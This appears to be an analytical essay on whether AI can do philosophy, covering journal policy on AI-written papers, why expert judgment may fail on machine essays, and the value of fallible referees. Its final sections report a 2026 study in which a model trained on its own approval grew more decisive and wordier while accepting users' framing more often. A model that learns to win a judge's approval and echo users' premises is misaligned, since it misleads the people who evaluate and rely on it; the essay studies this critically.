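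This shows that spreading good work is one purpose of journals, perhaps the main one, but not that journals can ignore their effect on careers. As the policy at *Philosophy & Public Affairs* points out, philosophers have other ways to share ideas but few other ways to identify talent. A rare sleepwriter would do little harm to hiring, but thousands of AI-written papers could make publication records nearly useless for judging candidates.

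The paper in Bob's case is also excellent by assumption. In practice, referees have to judge quality and sometimes get it wrong, so a paper's source can matter even to someone who cares only about quality. Suppose referees approve 70 percent of good papers and 20 percent of weak ones. If 30 percent of human-written submissions are good, an approved human-written paper has a 60 percent chance of being good (0.21 / 0.35). If only 5 percent of AI-written submissions are good, an approved AI-written paper has about a 16 percent chance (0.035 / 0.225). The numbers are invented, but the effect will occur whenever judges are fallible and one source produces a larger share of weak work.

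A formal proof avoids this problem because a proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the system that wrote it fails in 999 of 1,000 attempts. Readers can also check the formal statement without trusting the author.

Eric Schwitzgebel's argument in Daily Nous in July relies on the same difference. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and expertise, so they need what he calls evidence about evidence, meaning signs that a text is worth their attention, such as publication in a demanding journal or authorship by an expert. He also thinks authors who approve a model's draft can easily let an approximate word stand, whereas authors who write their own sentences respond to considerations they may not be aware of.

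Dale Miller, a commenter, objected that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's merit that the author hardly matters. Another commenter replied that papers in top journals vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the subject longer than any referee. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he was not sure how much he should prefer an unknown person's paper to an AI's paper from the same journal. His uncertainty seems right, provided the journal's referees catch a model's mistakes about as well as a person's.

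Schwitzgebel's case also depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, which may not stay true. If AI-written submissions became better on average than human ones, the calculation above would favour AI. For now, Easwaran's count of one promising paper in a dozen suggests that editors have some reason to be suspicious, at least of papers in which they can recognise AI.

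Eva and colleagues want every AI-written paper to have a human sponsor, who would check the citations and vouch for the quality. They also suggest limits, such as one sponsored paper per philosopher per year. This could raise the share of good papers among AI submissions, because a sponsor with one chance would presumably choose carefully. But the scheme works only if authors admit that they used AI. Eli Alshanetsky makes a similar objection to requiring human authorship. He argues that without a public way to verify authorship, journals would have to rely on pledges and editors' instincts. That would favour authors whom editors already trust and undermine anonymous review.

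Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked in July whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. He asked the same about a convincing AI-written answer to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. By November an AI had found such a proof, and mathematicians could rely on it without reading it all because Lean had checked it. Someone would have to read an answer to the hard problem closely to find out whether it was convincing, and Schwitzgebel asks which of the many candidates deserve that effort.

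### Whether the thinking is the point

Goldstein told Daily Nous that his goal was "to discover new, important truths". Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks this goal rests on a misunderstanding of philosophy. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about free will, morality and knowledge for millennia and will never settle on a "pile of truths". He considers philosophy closer to literature than to science, an expression of a particular person's outlook and voice, so it matters where ideas come from. He also thinks conversation with other philosophers is essential to the work, and objects to colleagues who would rather sit alone with a chatbot.

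One commenter replied that philosophy's record looks bad because the questions it has answered are no longer considered part of it. Whether matter consists of atoms and what motion is were once philosophical questions. Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results even when they don't agree on truths. They know, for example, which objections a given theory of mind has to answer. AI could be very good at finding such results, since much of the work is trying many objections against many versions of a theory.

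These are good replies to Kaufman's pessimism, but another commenter offered a version of his view that doesn't depend on that pessimism. Even if philosophy aims at truths, working something out may be valuable for the person who does it, and this could outweigh any gain in efficiency. Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, seems to have a similar concern. In Weinberg (2026, *New*), he introduces an annual volume on the philosophy of AI and says that philosophical progress is about more than accumulating true claims. Because AI can now produce a superficially plausible paper from a single request, he puts particular weight on the conference that will accompany the volume.

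None of this shows that a journal should reject an excellent AI-written paper, because people can still think for themselves after the journal publishes it. Greco compares a philosopher who would keep AI out of the subject to a doctor who hopes nobody else cures cancer, because looking for the cure gives the doctor's life meaning. He argues that if philosophy papers benefit anyone besides their authors, we should want good ones from any source.

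Daniel Groll answered that a philosophy paper is no use to people who can't appreciate it, whereas a cure works even on patients who know nothing about it. He worries that philosophers could lose the ability to appreciate philosophy if they left the writing to AI, since they acquire it largely by doing philosophy. Greco granted that understanding takes active work. But he enjoys working through proofs in logic without expecting to discover any, and he suggested that philosophers might come to read AI's papers in the same way.

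Groll's point shows another difference between philosophical arguments and formal proofs. Once Lean has verified a theorem, mathematicians can use it even if no one understands the proof yet, but philosophers can do very little with the conclusion of an argument they have not understood.

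## What passing for an expert shows when the standard is disputed

Imagine that a philosophy department reads 20 essays, half by colleagues elsewhere and half by a language model, and sorts them no better than chance. Many people would conclude that the model writes philosophy as well as the colleagues do. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Experts cannot tell the machine's work from an expert's.
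2. So the two do not differ in any way that experts can detect.
3. Experts can detect what makes philosophy good.
4. So the machine's work is as good as the expert's.

No experiment has established step 1 for philosophy, and the experts on Dennett did much better than chance. But models have improved a lot since then, and a future experiment could easily turn out differently, so it matters whether the rest of the argument from indistinguishability is sound.

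### Failing to sort essays and failing to see a difference

Small experiments often miss real differences. Suppose that experts who see one human essay and one machine essay can pick the human one 60 percent of the time. With 20 choices, a researcher would normally want at least 15 right answers before reporting that experts can tell the difference, because guessing produces that many only about 2 percent of the time. The experts would reach 15 in about one experiment out of eight. The other seven would be reported as showing that experts cannot tell the essays apart. With 200 choices, the experiment would detect the difference about 86 percent of the time.

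Short texts, such as the 40-word answers in the Dennett experiment, can hide a difference in the same way. A grandmaster and a club player who have memorised the same opening may play identical first moves, but nobody would infer from those moves that they are equally strong.

Even a huge experiment with long essays would not get us from step 1 to step 2, because the judges' task is to say who wrote each essay. Suppose they all see that one essay in each pair is clearly better, but half of them expect people to write better philosophy than machines and the other half expect the opposite. As a group, they will name the right author in only half of the cases, even though every judge sees the difference in quality.

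Blind ratings avoid this problem because raters judge quality directly. But they rely even more heavily on step 3, because a rating can be compared only with other ratings.

### Whether experts detect what makes philosophy good

The argument works only if experts would notice any difference in quality large enough to matter, including in texts unlike those they usually read. It is not enough that they often recognise good philosophy, which few people would deny.

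The best-known case of judges failing badly is the Sokal hoax. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article on quantum gravity in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, and then revealed that it was a parody. The article treated physical reality as a social and linguistic construct and implied that even the value of pi depends on history. It quoted theorists the editors admired and drew political conclusions they liked. The journal did not use outside referees at the time, and the editors did not ask a physicist to read the article. They later said they had found it odd and asked for cuts, which Sokal refused to make, but were interested to see a scientist engaging with their field.

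The editors' acceptance of Sokal's article was therefore good evidence of what they found attractive but poor evidence that the article made sense. Most physicists would have spotted the nonsense within a page or two, so the hoax doesn't show that nobody could have told the difference. Sokal later wrote that the publication proved little beyond the low standards of one journal. He also knew where the nonsense was because he had put it there. AI-written essays usually have no such author, so if a model writes an elegant but empty essay, nobody can come forward to reveal it.

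Judges can also overestimate the originality of honest work. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes the judges' comments on a 2024 contest with 90 entries. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that proposed definitions of philosophy and wisdom. One judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, noticed that many of its interesting ideas had already appeared in the writings of the Rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI. He thought he would have significantly overestimated the essay's originality if, like many academic philosophers, he had not known those writings. A language model is trained on far more text than any judge has read, so judges are probably more likely to make this mistake with a machine's essay than with a person's.

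Experts from different traditions may judge philosophy by different standards. A commenter on Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) imagines a model trained to write exquisite philosophy, all in the style of Jacques Derrida. Philosophers in the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit argument, would call the result bad philosophy. A committed phenomenologist, who starts from how things appear in experience, might say an analytic model's output was too bad to count as philosophy at all. A panel drawn from one tradition could show at most that the machine's work is as good as an expert's by that tradition's standard.

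### What an essay reveals about its author's ability

People also infer from a good essay that its author can do philosophy. Alan Turing defended a version of this inference in 1950, when he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether one could pass for a person in typed conversation. To the objection that a machine might write a sonnet without understanding it, he replied that examiners already ask questions to tell whether a student has understood something or learned it by rote. He imagined an examiner asking why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day when a spring or winter's day might have done as well.

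Klowden and Tao similarly suggested in March that people could still recognise fundamental understanding by asking for an explanation and defence of how a work came about, but they wondered whether future systems would pass that test too. A reader cannot ask an essay follow-up questions, so an essay alone is weaker evidence of ability than the conversation Turing proposed.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that even a convincing conversation would not be enough to show intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Their machine takes whatever the judge types, finds a stored conversation that begins that way, and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a thing produces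 its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because if ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible answers of 40 words, far too many to store. Language models do not work by looking up stored answers either, as the low overlap between the Dennett model's answers and Dennett's books illustrates. Block's example shows only that good output does not guarantee ability. Ability may still be the best explanation of the output, and this explanation becomes stronger as the questions become more varied and less like anything in the training data.

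None of this affects a proof that Lean has accepted. Suppose Block's programmers had stored a correct formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the machine printed it on request. The proof would establish the theorem just as well as if a brilliant mathematician had written it, because it is evidence about the zeta function regardless of what produced it. We would still be wrong to expect the machine to prove anything the programmers had not stored.

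The soundness of a philosophical argument doesn't depend on its author either. Block's objection matters only where readers accept part of an essay on trust because they think its author is capable.

### The symmetry reply

Defenders of machine philosophy can answer all these doubts with one argument. Philosophers judge one another's work by reading it, with no answer key to check it against, so if expert judgment cannot certify a machine's essay, it cannot certify a person's either. Turing similarly argued that we cannot observe other people's thoughts but politely assume that they have them.

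The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a more positive version in *Can AI do philosophy?*, pointing out that people know many things they cannot check, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with its apparent history in place. Philosophers also seem to know that some once-popular theories are false. Evolution did not select people for getting such questions right, yet they acquired some ability to answer them, so developers who aim directly at philosophical competence might do better. This is a good reason to think a machine could have philosophical knowledge, but we cannot use it to judge whether a particular essay contains any.

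One response is to accept the symmetry and be sceptical about all philosophy. Few philosophers will want to, and the position is awkward to defend because the argument for it is itself philosophy, which experts would have to assess.

A more appealing response is that human philosophy does not depend on one panel's verdict. In the 1930s the logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could help to verify it. Critics spent decades on this view, asking among other things whether it passed its own test, and hardly anyone defends it now. Over a long period, criticism comes from judges with different training and interests, who are less likely to all share one mistake. But an AI-written essay could go through the same process, so this response separates old philosophy from new. A colleague's paper from last month has not had decades of criticism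 either. Critics also cannot give that much attention to thousands of essays, and they tend to choose the ones that early readers liked.

Readers have good reason to trust a philosopher whose earlier work has held up, which might seem to favour people over AI. But if "held up" only means that other philosophers still approve of the work, the track record consists of more expert judgments and is open to the same doubts. A record on questions with known answers would be independent evidence. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several AI systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. The developers would see which system does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers on questions nobody can check.

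The plan depends on whether skill carries over from checkable questions to philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may not, because getting ethics right could require the right starting intuitions, which success in physics does not guarantee. AI has now settled many open problems in mathematics, including some famous ones, so if success on checkable questions were enough, philosophers who appeal to track record would have to accept that the best systems already have better credentials than almost any philosopher. Most philosophers would reject that conclusion, presumably because they doubt that the skill carries over.

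The most convincing answer is that philosophers learned to recognise good work by reading human authors, and the signs they rely on may be less informative in a machine's essay. Klowden and Tao explain that a mathematician's sense of "smell" used to work because people with good intuition tended to write convincing proofs that were mostly right, while people without it made superficial mistakes that gave them away. AI separates the look of a work from the thinking that normally produces it. Similarly, a person who writes fluently and relates their argument to a large literature has usually spent years on the subject, but a model can produce a similar-looking paper in a minute. Expert judgment could therefore be fairly reliable for people's essays and much less so for machines'.

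This breaks the symmetry, though perhaps only temporarily, because researchers can measure how well judges assess machine-written essays with planted flaws, and judges can learn new signs.

Ethics may be a special case. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts to new cases, such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that AI systems extend those concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. If so, the standard for both human and machine philosophy includes the approval people would give after careful reflection, which a panel's quick verdict may not match. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this could not cover all of philosophy, since whether God exists does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

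### Recognising good philosophy without a theory of it

Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks the underlying problem is that nobody can explain how people recognise good philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in one respect. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing flaws, but a philosophical debate may have no fixed number of rounds after which it is over. He compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can keep revising its answer. The computer eventually settles on the right answer, but someone watching it never knows whether the current answer is the final one.

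In his 2024 post, Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators were then notorious for giving people six fingers, but he expected developers to solve the problem eventually. Anyone can see when a hand is wrong, anatomy is well understood, and developers can always take more photographs, but philosophy has none of these advantages. In a comment on the post, Dai worries that AI might seem to get better at philosophy when it had improved less than it seemed, or not at all, and that it would then be hard to persuade people not to trust it.

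Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and being changed by the experience in ways that affect how one does both in future. One could train a model only to evaluate, then search for whatever it scores highest. Dai grants that this might work, but sees no basis for confidence in it because it leaves out the other two activities. There is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and nobody can observe how their thinking changes.

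Because philosophers agree with one another much less than mathematicians do, they have more need of a theory of good work. Mathematicians judged proofs successfully for more than two thousand years before anyone had a satisfactory formal account of what a proof is, so one could object that people can recognise good work without a theory of it. But mathematicians also agreed with one another most of the time, which gave them some assurance that they were recognising something real.

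Others doubt that philosophy is so unusual. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the Oxford philosopher's view that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, systems that can automate mathematics and science should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, people have partly formalised mathematical and scientific reasoning but have nothing remotely similar for philosophy. In the comments on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), someone suggests that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences.

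Strohmaier is more optimistic, for reasons that do not depend on AI passing for an expert. He points out that questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in others. A problem in metaphysics, for example, may depend on semantics, the theory of knowledge or even physics. No person can follow all these connections, but a large number of AI agents could. They could find relevant claims in distant debates, formalise published theories and use software to search for counterexamples. Clumsy prose would not matter, and he thinks the kind of originality AI has already shown in discovering algorithms is enough for this work.

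Strohmaier expects the most from decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where programs can check many of the results. Benzmüller's small counterexample about Gödel's axioms is a good example of what such work could produce. In other areas of philosophy, Strohmaier expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium" by exploring thousands of options and ways of combining philosophers' judgments. This is less convincing, because several incompatible positions might each be stable, and someone would still have to choose between them. In October he acknowledged that there was still no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem.

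Noichl's 2024 pilot study, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, gives some idea of what the mapping might look like. It used language models to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, and to record whether each author argued for or against them. On the resulting map, papers attacking and defending the same argument formed separate clusters. Noichl doubted that the models of the time could write interesting philosophy by themselves, and thought they would mainly help philosophers find their way around existing positions. Strohmaier expects such maps to lead to solutions, and thinks that spending more on computing will keep improving the results. Continued improvement seems plausible where a program can reject the failures, but where only fallible judges can do so, a larger search also finds more bad arguments that appeal to them.

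### How much an approval is worth

A fallible judge's approval may be only weak evidence that an essay is good. Suppose that half of 100 essays are good, and that a judge approves 60 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones. The judge then approves 30 good essays and 20 bad ones, so approval raises the chance that an essay is good from 50 percent to 60 percent.

A second judge with the same accuracy helps only if the two make different mistakes:

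| Who approves the essay | Good essays approved | Bad essays approved | Chance that an approved essay is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% |
| Two independent judges | 18 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 69% |
| Two judges, the second copying the first half the time | 24 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 63% |
| Two judges with identical errors | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% |

If the judges are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that an essay is good by 1.5, which is 60 divided by 40, and each rejection divides them by 1.5. To be at least 95 percent sure that the essay is good, we would need eight more approvals than rejections. Journals rarely consult that many referees, and real referees are not fully independent. Model judges are cheap enough to consult by the dozen, but their judgments overlap so much that the extra verdicts would add little.

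Acceptance is even weaker evidence when authors keep resubmitting. Suppose an author sends an essay to up to five journals, one at a time, until one accepts it, and each journal uses one independent judge of this kind. A good essay will get in somewhere 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and a bad one 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A reader who knows only that some journal accepted the essay should put the chance that it is good at about 52 percent.

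By comparison, suppose a proof checker accepts every correct formal proof and, on a pessimistic estimate, one faulty proof in a million. If a proof has a 50 percent chance of being correct before it is checked, acceptance raises that chance to 99.9999 percent. Even if only one in 1,000 of a system's proofs were correct, an accepted proof would be correct about 99.9 percent of the time. Running the same checker again would add nothing, because it would repeat any mistake, but there is almost no doubt left to remove. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement is not the intended theorem.

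The calculation for essays also assumes that each essay is either good or bad. When philosophers dispute the standard, a judge's approval is evidence that the essay meets that judge's own standard. We therefore learn more when two philosophers from rival schools approve an essay than when two from the same school do. If two judges disagree, perhaps neither has made a mistake.

### Training a model to win approval

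The 40 percent in the calculation depends on which bad essays the judge sees, and a model that has learned what the judge likes may write more persuasive ones. If the judge came to approve 55 percent of bad essays and still approved 60 percent of good ones, an approved essay would have only a 52 percent chance of being good.

Some plans for improving machine philosophy involve training of this kind. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, developers use the grades to improve the systems, and the improved systems grade the next generation. The idea relies on people's usual ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. The graders would assess skill, not whether they agree with the conclusions. A podcast from Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, covers doubts about whether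 repeated self-evaluation would work well enough and whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than they are.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a small version of the idea at Google DeepMind, asking whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas, each a conflict between two duties, from four classic works of literature. They used a logic program to confirm that, in the formalised version of each dilemma, a person could fulfil either duty but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the point of view of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, judging every pair in both orders, and the training rewarded the winners.

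The judge was decent to start with. The researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. It picked the same argument in both orders for about two-thirds of the pairs, and those picks matched the human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. Where people had a very strong preference, the picks matched 93 percent of the time.

Training made the model use "must" and "should" much more and "because" and "though" less under all five ethical theories. Its answers also grew from 780 words to 1,078. The length penalty applied only to answers that were longer than the others in their group of eight, so it could not stop all eight from growing together.

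The researchers then gave the model tests it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
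| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and more consistent, which a reader could easily mistake for better judgment. It was no better at resisting a one-sided story, it accepted users' assumptions more often, and it did slightly worse on the fables, the only test with clearly correct answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from the most readily available premise, usually the user's. This would be a serious fault in philosophy, where so much depends on questioning premises.

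Training also made the model a less decisive judge. The share of argument pairs it left undecided, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the arguments, rose from 33.5 to 47.3 percent. On pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before. If later systems behaved the same way, each rung of the escalating ladder could have a less consistent grader than the one below.

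The researchers used one small model and trained each version only once. The drop on the fables is about three percentage points, and choosing a fable's moral is only loosely related to philosophical skill. The model always judged its own work, so the results do not show what would happen with a separate, stronger judge. The researchers did not ask people to read the trained model's arguments, so we do not know whether philosophers would have preferred them to the earlier ones.

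Training against a proof checker has a different drawback. Klowden and Tao worry that a model trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but give readers little insight. A model trained on philosophers' approval might write essays that philosophers find insightful, but they would need evidence other than their own approval to tell whether the arguments were good.
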